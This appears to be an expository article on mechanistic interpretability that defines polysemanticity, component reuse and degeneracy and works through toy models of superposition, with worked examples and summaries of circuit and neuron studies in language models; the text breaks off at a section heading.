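# Polysemanticity, component reuse and degeneracy: three relations between the parts of a neural network and what they do

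## Three relations between the parts of a network and what they do

Polysemanticity, component reuse and degeneracy are three relations between the parts of a neural network and what the network does. Polysemanticity means that one neuron responds to several unrelated features of the input. Component reuse means that the same part of the network performs the same operation in more than one task. Degeneracy means that structurally different circuits can each produce the same behaviour.

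Polysemanticity and component reuse are terms from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network computes its outputs. Degeneracy is a term from biology, and means that different components can achieve the same outcome in many ways. *Multistability and metastability* (Kelso, 2012) describes it at every level from the genetic code to social communication. In all three relations, parts and jobs don't match one to one, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one relation for evidence of another. For example, if a neuron responds to both French text and dates, that doesn't show that a second circuit could take over its work.

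### Neurons, heads and the residual stream

Most of the research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. This list, the residual stream, runs through all the layers of the network. Each layer has two kinds of component that take their input from the stream and add their output back to it. Attention heads mostly move information from one token position to another, while MLP blocks (short for multilayer perceptron) transform each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a sum,

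$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the initial encoding of the tokens and the other terms are the outputs of the heads and blocks so far. Because the contributions add up, a component in layer 2 can affect one in layer 20 directly. Researchers therefore draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever the output of one can reach the input of a later one.

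Neurons are in the MLP blocks. A block multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Each output of the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron. Since the function acts on every neuron separately, it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to. No operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates in this way.

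A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. The network often represents it as a direction in activation space, meaning a pattern over many neurons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers use "feature" both for the property and for the internal pattern that carries it. Philosophers call the property the content and the pattern the vehicle. In polysemanticity, one vehicle has several contents, so "feature" has to mean the property in its definition.

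### Ablation, patching and circuits

Researchers find out what a part does by interfering with it. The crudest method is ablation, which sets the component's activation to zero or to its average and measures how much worse the network performs. A drop in accuracy suggests that the network relied on the component, though removing almost any large set of parts does some harm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, correct for this by also ablating a random set with the same number of heads and blocks, and count only the damage beyond what the random set causes. Setting the activation to zero is also questionable, because the network may never have produced that value in training, and later layers may fail only because the value is unfamiliar.

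Patching avoids unusual activation values by replacing a component's activation with its activation on another input. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the network. The researcher first runs a clean prompt, such as "The capital of France is", and a corrupt prompt with Italy in place of France, storing the activations from both. The third run repeats one of the prompts, but with a single component's activation taken from the other. Using the Italy activation in the France run tests whether the component is necessary for the answer "Paris", while using the France activation in the Italy run tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer.

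A circuit is a set of components and connections that suffices for a given behaviour under a stated test. The usual test patches everything outside the circuit and measures how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, which is called its faithfulness. The result depends a good deal on the choice of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*) took image-model circuits that had passed a test on sampled images and checked them on every input in a small region around those images. Only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent passed, depending on the dataset.

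Sufficiency alone is also too easy a test. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) points out that the full model is both necessary and sufficient for everything it does, so an ideal circuit should be minimal as well. Finding minimal circuits is computationally intractable in general, so *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) drops minimality from its definition. A published circuit is normally a small one found by a search procedure, and smaller ones may exist.

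### The definitions

Polysemanticity relates a neuron to features. If $R(u)$ is the set of features to which neuron $u$ responds, the neuron is polysemantic when $R(u)$ contains at least two unrelated features. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that interventions on the neuron must change the behaviour associated with both features, which rules out responses that nothing later in the network uses. Whether features are unrelated is a human judgement, and a neuron that looks polysemantic may be responding to a single property for which people have no word. The usual explanation of polysemanticity is superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions, but polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition.

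Component reuse means that one component or circuit contributes to several tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gives induction heads as an obvious example. These attention heads help continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. Many tasks can use this operation. The paper contrasts such heads with specialised parts, such as a neuron that detects French.

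Degeneracy relates a behaviour to the circuits that suffice for it, and here some notation helps. Let $U$ be the set of components, $f$ the full network and $f_C$ the network with only circuit $C$ left working, while everything outside it ($\bar C$) stays at fixed values $\alpha$. Following Hadad and colleagues, call $C$ faithful on task $t$ if

$$\lVert f_C(x \mid \bar C=\alpha) - f(x)\rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ of the task},$$

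where $\delta$ is the error one is willing to tolerate. The family of minimal sufficient circuits for the task is then

$$\mathcal{M}_t=\{\,C\subseteq U : C \text{ is faithful on } t \text{ and no smaller circuit inside } C \text{ is}\,\}.$$

A behaviour is degenerate if $\mathcal{M}_t$ contains at least two circuits with different structures. A component is reused between tasks $s$ and $t$ only if it belongs to a circuit in $\mathcal{M}_s$ and a circuit in $\mathcal{M}_t$ and performs the same operation in both.

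Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network whose minimal circuits can all be found by hand. It has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components, whose outputs it combines by exclusive or (XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1). Component $v_1$ carries $x_2$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ both carry $x_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ both carry $x_1\oplus x_2$, and $v_6$ is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$. Component $v_1$ suffices alone, but so does the pair $\{v_2,v_4\}$, since $x_1\oplus(x_1\oplus x_2)=x_2$. There are five minimal circuits in all: $\{v_1\}$, and the four pairs that take one component from $\{v_2,v_3\}$ and one from $\{v_4,v_5\}$. The four pairs differ only in which copies they contain, which is redundancy, defined in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) as duplication of interchangeable elements. But $\{v_1\}$ differs in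 structure from every pair, so the behaviour is degenerate.

In the same toy example, a search that removes components one at a time can stop too early. Removing any one component from $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ makes it unfaithful, so the search stops there, although $v_1$ alone is faithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that this procedure does reach a minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Even then, it returns only one member of $\mathcal{M}_t$ and doesn't show how many others exist.

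Polysemanticity and reuse both relate one part of a network to many things, but those things are features in polysemanticity and tasks in reuse. A feature is a property of an input, while a task is a rule for getting from inputs to correct outputs. A task can depend on dozens of features, any of which may matter to dozens of other tasks. The two relations are easily confused because people say that a neuron "does many things" both when it responds to French and to dates and when it serves translation and summarising. The biological term "multifunctionality" also covers both cases, since *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* uses it for a single component that serves several functions, and a function there could be a response or a task. Degeneracy instead relates many circuits to one behaviour, so Kelso treats it as the complement of multifunctionality.

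### A small network with one relation at a time

An invented network shows that each relation can hold without the other two. It receives short messages and has two tasks. Task 1 is to flag French messages that contain a date, and task 2 is to flag French messages that contain a question. Each task has its own output, which switches on when the signals from its connected units total 2 or more. A unit sends 1 for each feature in the message that it responds to, except unit 5, which sends 2 if the message is in French and contains a date, and 0 otherwise. The table shows three versions of the network, with a dash where a version lacks a unit.

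| Unit | Responds to | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | French | – | tasks 1 and 2 | task 1 |
| 2 | date | – | task 1 | task 1 |
| 3 | question | task 2 | task 2 | task 2 |
| 4 | French | task 2 | – | task 2 |
| 5 | French and date together | – | – | task 1 |
| 6 | French; date | task 1 | – | – |
| Minimal circuits, task 1 | | {6} | {1, 2} | {1, 2} and {5} |
| Minimal circuits, task 2 | | {3, 4} | {1, 3} | {3, 4} |

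Version 1 has only polysemanticity. Unit 6 sends 1 for both an English message with a date and a French message without one, so it responds to two unrelated features, and task 1 needs both responses. Unit 6 is not used in task 2, and each task has just one minimal circuit.

Version 2 has only component reuse. Unit 1 detects French for both tasks, every unit responds to a single feature, and each task again has one minimal circuit.

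Version 3 is degenerate for task 1 because units 1 and 2 together are sufficient for the task, and so is unit 5, which computes the result differently. The tasks share no units. Unit 5 responds only when French and a date occur together, so it represents one compound property rather than two separate features.

The three versions also behave differently in experiments. In version 2, zeroing unit 1 stops both tasks, as one would expect from reuse. In version 3, zeroing any single unit leaves task 1 unaffected, so a researcher who ablated the units one by one would conclude that units 1, 2 and 5 are all irrelevant to it. Stopping the task requires zeroing unit 5 together with unit 1 or unit 2. In version 1, zeroing unit 6 stops task 1, just as zeroing an ordinary single-feature unit might, so the score on that task does not reveal that unit 6 is polysemantic. Detecting this requires recording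 the unit's responses to varied messages.

### Physical overlap and reuse

Two circuits can contain the same part without reusing it. In a modified version 2, a new unit 7 that responds to both dates and questions replaces units 2 and 3. The messages for task 1 never contain questions, and those for task 2 never contain dates. Both tasks still work, and both circuits now consist of units 1 and 7. Unit 1 is reused because it does the same thing in both tasks. Unit 7 detects dates in task 1 and questions in task 2, so it is only a physical overlap between the circuits. Ablation cannot distinguish reuse from physical overlap here, because zeroing either unit stops both tasks.

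Something similar happens in real language models. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) told five models whether a small graph has an arrow from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. With the same facts but different instructions, the models had to say whether a path leads from A through B to C in one task, and whether A connects directly to C in another. The researchers pushed one attention head's output up and down and measured how later parts responded. In the model Falcon-H1-1.5B, the effect of an early head on the next head they tracked went from −0.0145 under the path task to 0.00101 under the direct task (in standard deviations of response per standard deviation of push), while its effect on a third head more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238.

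Mohapatra and Bassett then used two simpler tasks, reporting whether A connects to B and reporting whether B connects to C. By editing an early activation in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they made each model switch from one fact to the other without changing the written instruction. The same heads now responded to different facts. To check whether the heads' influence on each other had also changed, they predicted a later head's response from a change in an earlier one. Predictions fitted separately to the edited and unedited conditions had 53.6 per cent less error in Gemma than predictions that averaged over both, but only 5.0 per cent less in Qwen, so the size of this shift differed a lot between the two models.

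These heads can still count as reused, depending on how their operation is described. "Pass on whichever fact the instruction picks out" describes what a head does both before and after the edit, so under that description the operation is the same. The narrower description "pass on whether A connects to B" fits only one of the two cases. A claim of reuse therefore has to name the operation and show that the component performs it in both tasks, which a list of shared heads does not do.

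### Degeneracy within one system and across systems

*Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004), a review of work on brain damage, distinguishes two kinds of degeneracy. In the first, one brain has several systems that can sustain the same function, either active together or with some latent. In the second, each person has only one such system, but which system it is varies between people. de Wit and Matheson (2022) report evidence of both kinds in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*.

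The distinction also applies to artificial networks. If one trained network has two structurally different circuits in $\mathcal{M}_t$, the degeneracy is within the system. If two networks trained from different random starting points each have one minimal circuit for the task, and those circuits differ, the degeneracy is across systems. Only degeneracy within a network can protect it from damage, because an ablated network cannot use another network's circuit. Degeneracy across systems makes it risky to generalise, because an average effect over many brains or models may describe none of them. *Brain’s Best Kept Secret* makes this point by writing the relation between input and output as $y=f_i(x)$, with a separate function for each organism $i$, and warns that blocking the same ion channel can have different effects in different brains.

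Finding two different circuits in one network is not enough to establish degeneracy. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* sets three conditions: identify several solutions that produce the same behaviour, characterise their internal organisation, and test them in contexts they were not selected for. The last two are easy to skip. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches in the same model returned circuits with different connections that carried out the same computation. They call this circuit degeneracy, and it fits the definition above. But the differences lie in which connections the search happened to keep, so this is a weaker finding than two different ways of solving the task.

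### Grain

Whether any of the three relations holds depends on the grain, meaning the size of the parts in the description. At the coarsest grain, the whole network is a single component that serves every task. Reuse is then trivially universal, and degeneracy is trivially impossible because each task has only one minimal circuit. De Wit and Matheson make the same point about the whole brain, but add that reuse persists when researchers divide the brain into a thousand regions and appears even in single neurons of a roundworm.

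In a language model, two tasks can share a circuit when the parts are attention heads and MLP blocks but not when the parts are MLP neurons. Li and Subramani studied models with 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons. When the parts were heads and blocks, circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily, and ablating a task's own circuit harmed performance on that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit. When the parts were neurons, only the circuits of closely related tasks overlapped, and ablating a task's own circuit did far more harm than ablating another task's.

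The choice of grain also applies to connections. One can test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, or only the connections that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every connection raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the existence of several sufficient circuits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention heads, like neurons, can be polysemantic, so moving to larger parts does not remove polysemanticity. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has any single correct decomposition. If they are right, no one grain is the correct one for settling these questions, and a claim about reuse or degeneracy is incomplete unless it states its grain.

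A description of degeneracy should also include the tolerated error. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which studies simulated networks constrained by maps of real neural wiring, lists among its open questions how the required parts vary with the accepted error and how many distinct circuits suffice. In the invented network, the number of sufficient circuits can depend on the accepted error. Suppose unit 5 in version 3 misses one in twenty of the French messages with a date. If task 1 allows no errors, units 1 and 2 form the only minimal circuit. If it allows a five per cent error rate on those messages, unit 5 suffices again, and the behaviour is degenerate.

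## Superposition: how a neuron comes to respond to several features

A layer of 1,000 neurons can have at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network represents more features than that, so some of their directions have to overlap. Several interpretability papers had speculated about superposition before 2022, and mathematicians had long studied a closely related technique, compressed sensing, which recovers a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a shorter list of measurements. Nobody has a list of a real network's true features, so they can't be counted. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they knew in advance.

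### The toy model

Each input is a list of $n$ numbers, $f_1,\dots,f_n$, one for each feature. A number is 0 with probability $S$, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A high $S$ makes the features sparse, as many real ones seem to be: very few words in ordinary text refer to Martin Luther King. The network first squeezes the list into a hidden vector $h$ with only $m$ entries, where $m<n$:

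$$h = Wf = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, w_i .$$

The column $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. The network then tries to recover the original list with

$$f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $b$ is a learned constant for each feature, called the bias. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

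$$L=\sum_{f}\sum_i I_i\,(f_i-f'_i)^2 .$$

The weights reflect that some features matter more than others. For example, a detector for floppy ears is very useful to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on how sparse they were. When the features were dense, it represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

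### Interference and sparsity

Before the bias and the ReLU, the network's estimate of feature $i$ is

$$w_i\cdot h = \lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j .$$

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference, which comes from other active features whose directions overlap with $w_i$. Once features outnumber dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and practice, give the minimum for directions of length 1:

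$$\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2\ \ge\ \frac{n(n-m)}{m}.$$

For five features in two dimensions the minimum is 7.5, and a regular pentagon reaches it exactly.

In the version without a ReLU, all of this overlap costs accuracy. Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks to show that the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)^2+\sum_{i\ne j} I_j\,(w_j\cdot w_i)^2 .$$

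Representing another feature lowers the first sum, but it raises the second if the feature's direction overlaps with others. In a linear network, the decrease never outweighs the increase.

The ReLU removes some of the interference. Suppose only feature $j$ is active, with value 1. The network's estimate of an inactive feature $i$ is then $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j+b_i)$. If the two directions point away from each other, $w_i\cdot w_j$ is negative and the ReLU returns 0, which is correct. If the dot product is slightly positive, a negative bias can still bring the estimate to 0, though it also shrinks the estimate of feature $i$ when that feature is active.

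The remaining error comes mostly from inputs where several features are active together, and sparsity makes these inputs rare. If each feature is active with probability $p=1-S$, independently of the others, storing an extra feature helps on a fraction $p$ of inputs, but it collides with any given other feature on only a fraction $p^2$. Halving $p$ therefore halves the benefit but cuts the collisions to a quarter.

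Real features are not independent, and which ones occur together affects how a network arranges them. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on pairs of features that never occurred together, the networks gave them opposite directions. The networks gave features that always occurred together perpendicular directions where there was room, and neighbouring directions where there was not. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap between correlated features can help, because each one's contribution reinforces the estimate of the other. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) includes co-occurrence in its measure of interference, which is zero for two features that are never active together, whatever the angle between them. The measure does not count the error that occurs when a single active feature produces a false reading of an absent one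 and the ReLU does not remove it.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, which Shi and colleagues work out in full, has two features and a single hidden number:

$$h=f_1-f_2 .$$

If each feature is either 0 or 1, and is independently active with probability 0.05, then both are absent on 90.25 per cent of inputs, exactly one is present on 9.5 per cent, and both are present on 0.25 per cent, or one input in 400. The ReLU decoder estimates $f_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. Both estimates are correct unless both features are present, in which case the features cancel, $h$ is 0 and both estimates are 0.

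One can score a decoder by $R^2$, the share of a feature's variance that it explains. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The decoder's mean squared error on each feature is $p^2$ and the feature's variance is $p(1-p)$, so

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1-\frac{p}{1-p}\approx 0.947 \quad\text{at } p=0.05 .$$

The best linear decoder does much worse. The covariance of $f_1$ with $h$ is $p(1-p)$ and the variance of $h$ is $2p(1-p)$, which gives

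$$R^2=\frac{[\,p(1-p)\,]^2}{p(1-p)\cdot 2p(1-p)}=\frac12$$

at every level of sparsity. The reason is easy to see from its formula, which at $p=0.05$ is $0.05+h/2$. When only feature 1 is present, it estimates $f_1$ as 0.55 instead of 1. When only feature 2 is present, it estimates $f_1$ as −0.45 instead of 0. Making the features rarer doesn't help, because these errors don't need a collision.

The alternative to sharing is to store feature 1 perfectly and always report feature 2 as absent. This has a total squared error of $p=0.05$, against $2p^2=0.005$ for the shared code, so sharing has the lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. This comparison slightly favors sharing, because the alternative could reduce its error to 0.0475 by reporting the average value of feature 2 instead of 0. Sharing would then have the lower error only when $p$ is below one third.

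Elhage and colleagues also trained networks of this size while varying the sparsity and importance of one feature. Depending on these values, the network dropped that feature, let it share the dimension or gave it the whole dimension, with sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind added a fourth outcome, in which the network gives two common and important features the same direction and so can't tell them apart. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who replicated the experiment, found that the boundaries look quite different with other activation functions. The evidence that features can share a dimension therefore seems stronger than the evidence about exactly when they do.

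### Three features in two neurons

Now take three features and two neurons, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12\\[2pt] 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row gives the weights of one neuron. Neuron 1 computes $f_1-\tfrac12 f_2-\tfrac12 f_3$, so it responds positively to $f_1$ and negatively to $f_2$ and $f_3$. Neuron 2 computes $0.87\,(f_2-f_3)$, so it responds only to $f_2$ and $f_3$. The table shows the neurons' activations and the decoder's estimates, $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h)$, when each active feature has the value 1.

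| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Estimates of features 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Neither neuron identifies a feature by itself. An activation of −0.5 in neuron 1 could mean feature 2 or feature 3, and only neuron 2's activation distinguishes them. Together, the two neurons exactly identify any feature that is active alone. When two features are active, the decoder recovers the right features, but at half strength. When all three are equally active, the hidden vector is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder could tell the two inputs apart. If each feature is active with probability 0.05, two or more are active on only about 0.7 per cent of inputs.

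### When the axes of a layer mean something

In this toy model, the particular mixture of features in each neuron is arbitrary. Rotating the whole triangle of directions by any angle replaces $W$ with $OW$ for a rotation matrix $O$, and the network's outputs stay the same because $(OW)^\top(OW)=W^\top W$. But no rotation makes either neuron respond to just one feature. For that, the other two directions would both have to be perpendicular to the neuron's axis. In a plane, this would put them on the same line, but they are 120 degrees apart.

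If a layer applies a nonlinear function to each activation separately, as an MLP block does, the axes matter because rotating the activation vector first changes the result. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for the axes of such a basis.

A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When they were active 20 to 50 per cent of the time, the three most important features each had their own neuron and the next three shared the remaining two. At 5 to 8 per cent, all five neurons were polysemantic and together represented eight features. Below about 4 per cent, each feature corresponded to a pair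 of neurons.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use a counting argument in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* to explain why polysemanticity has to appear somewhere. If a layer of $m$ neurons represents $n$ features, and each feature affects at least one neuron, then the neurons respond to at least $n/m$ features on average. When $n$ is larger than $m$, at least one neuron must respond to two or more features. Other neurons may still respond to only one, as in the toy networks. The argument doesn't show that the features sharing a neuron are unrelated, which polysemanticity requires. Polysemanticity also doesn't imply that there are more features than neurons, since neurons can become polysemantic in other ways even when every feature could have its own dimension.

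### A definition in terms of directions and a decoder

Because neuron responses depend on the choice of axes, Shi and colleagues define superposition without mentioning neurons. They take their definition from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. A set of features is in superposition, at a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if it meets two conditions:

- every feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set, so that $w_i\cdot w_j\neq 0$;
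- a single decoder recovers every feature in the set with $R^2\ge 1-\varepsilon$.

The second condition excludes features that overlap so badly that the network has in effect lost them. The superposition is linear if a linear decoder recovers the feature well enough, and non-linear otherwise. At a tolerance of 0.1, the two features in $h=f_1-f_2$, with $p=0.05$, are in non-linear superposition. At a tolerance of 0.05, they narrowly fail the second condition because their $R^2$ of 0.947 is below 0.95.

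The two conditions can hold even when there are no more features than dimensions, so Shi and colleagues separately count how many features a decoder can recover per dimension. A count above 1 means that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. In the two-feature example, the count is 2 with the ReLU decoder and 0 with a linear one at any tolerance below one half. Researchers often look for a feature by training a linear classifier, or probe, on a layer's activations, but a poor score doesn't show that the feature is absent, because a nonlinear decoder might still recover it.

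*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives conditions under which a network can recover which features are active. Roughly, if recovery must succeed on every possible input, the number of features active at once is limited to the order of $\sqrt m$, but if it only has to succeed on almost all random inputs, that number can be proportional to $m$.

### Storing features and computing with them

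A useful layer has to compute new features as well as preserve old ones. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, which could now be negative. Since $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the obvious method uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were dense, each neuron helped compute the output for only one feature. As the features became sparser, each neuron contributed to more of the outputs. When each feature was active one time in a thousand, all the neurons were highly polysemantic and still computed useful approximations.

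"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a network in which one neuron responds to two features. Such a neuron might receive feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, then feed output A with weight ½ and output B with weight 2. If A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2. Output A correctly receives 1, but output B wrongly receives 4. If B is −1, the activation is ½, so output B correctly receives 1 and output A wrongly receives only ¼. Almost all the interference therefore falls on output B. Another neuron strongly inhibits output B when the false signal would appear, and the final ReLU turns the resulting negative number into zero.

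Computing outputs takes far more width than storing them. Shi and colleagues report a proof by Adler and Shavit (2024) about tasks in which each output is the AND of two yes-or-no features, meaning that it is on only when both are. If only a fixed number of features are active at a time, a layer can store $k$ such outputs in a width of order $\log k$. But a network with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision needs a width of at least order $\sqrt{k\log k}$ if it must be able to compute any ordering of the $k$ outputs on demand. For a million outputs, ignoring constant factors, these widths are about 14 and 3,700. The lower bound applies to a network that has to handle the whole family of tasks, so a network that computes one particular function may need much less width.

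A construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024), also in the survey, shows how to compute many ANDs with shared neurons. It connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and sets the bias so that the neuron fires only when at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both input 3 and input 8 shows whether both inputs are on. Other pairs also activate some of these neurons, but rarely many at once. The width that the theorem guarantees is enough grows only as the eighth power of $\log d$ for $d$ inputs. But with a million inputs that power is about 25 billion, so the theorem doesn't give a useful size for a real network.

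Training can produce computation in superposition, but in one task this depended on the choice of loss. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and the network beat one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had added a linear mixture of the features to the target, and that the advantage disappeared without it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the task without the mixture. With squared error, it handled half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more, it spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons and used each neuron for 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activation pattern onto the neurons of another, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair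 they tested.

### Compound words in language models

Recognising a two-word phrase such as "social security" is an AND of the same sort, because the previous word must be "social" and the current one "security". There are far too many common phrases for each to have its own neuron, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in how real language models recognise them. Using probes restricted to a few neurons, they searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that fired on one of 21 two-word phrases but not on either word when it appeared with other words. Many individual neurons met this criterion almost perfectly.

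The same neurons turned out to fire on a huge variety of unrelated phrases in ordinary text. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Someone looking only at its strongest activations would have missed this, because 16 of the top 20 in a sample of ten billion tokens were on German words beginning with "Schönhe".

A group of such neurons can still identify a phrase. Suppose that three neurons each fire with strength 1 on a hundred phrases, and that "social security" is the only phrase that activates all three. Their activations then sum to 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for any other phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that behave much like this. Each fires on many other inputs, and more strongly on some of them than on "social security", but the sum of their activations separates "social security"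 almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data.

Phrases suit superposition especially well because they exclude one another. Any token completes exactly one two-token phrase, so two of these features are never active at the same position and can't collide as they can in $h=f_1-f_2$. The network only has to suppress false readings from a single active phrase, which the toy models do with large input weights and negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues found that combination mostly in the first quarter of the MLP layers. In the middle layers they found neurons that seemed to respond to just one feature, such as the text being in French. The toy model would predict this for common and important features, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that rare additional responses are very hard to rule out.

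This is good evidence that early neurons respond to many unrelated phrases and carry more information together than separately, but weaker evidence about what the models do with that information, since a probe can add up the activations of three neurons even if no later layer does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons add to the residual stream, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about who wrote the last of the four Gospels and one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases.

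The evidence from image models is also disputed. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that InceptionV1, an early image classifier, has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, as one would expect if superposition increases with sparsity and the features in those layers are rarer. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for those neurons.

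## Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity when they record what a neuron responds to. Superposition is a hypothesis about why it happens. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited this neuron in arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

Neurons can also be polysemantic when the network has room for every feature, or when it doesn't represent features as directions at all.

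### Rotating two features

Take two unrelated features and two neurons, so that there is no shortage of room. The network could give each feature its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives instead

$$W=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.71 & -0.71\\ 0.71 & 0.71\end{pmatrix}.$$

Neuron 1 now computes $0.71\,(f_1-f_2)$ and neuron 2 computes $0.71\,(f_1+f_2)$. Both respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. Yet the two directions, which are the columns of $W$, don't overlap at all:

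$$w_1\cdot w_2=\tfrac12(1\times(-1)+1\times1)=0 .$$

A linear decoder recovers the features exactly, as $f_1=0.71\,(h_1+h_2)$ and $f_2=0.71\,(h_2-h_1)$, even when both are present. Rotating the activations back by 45 degrees puts one feature on each axis. No rotation could do this for three features in two neurons. In a real network, though, nobody knows in advance whether such a rotation exists or which one to try.

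Training may avoid this arrangement if the layer has a nonlinear function, because the function can introduce errors. With a ReLU, neuron 1 outputs 0 instead of −0.71 when only feature 2 is present, and the decoder then wrongly estimates both features as 0.5. But adding a bias of 0.71 to neuron 1 prevents this error by keeping the ReLU's input from going negative, and later layers can subtract the bias.

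Sometimes the computation itself calls for mixtures. One way to multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$ is

$$xy=\frac{(x+y)^2}{4}-\frac{(x-y)^2}{4},$$

with some neurons approximating the first square and others the second. A researcher who varied $x$ and $y$ one at a time would find that each neuron responds to both. One could reply that the sum and the difference are the network's real features, in which case each neuron has only one. It is hard to see a similar reply for a neuron that fires on "prime factors" and "International Coven".

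### Codes without a direction for each feature

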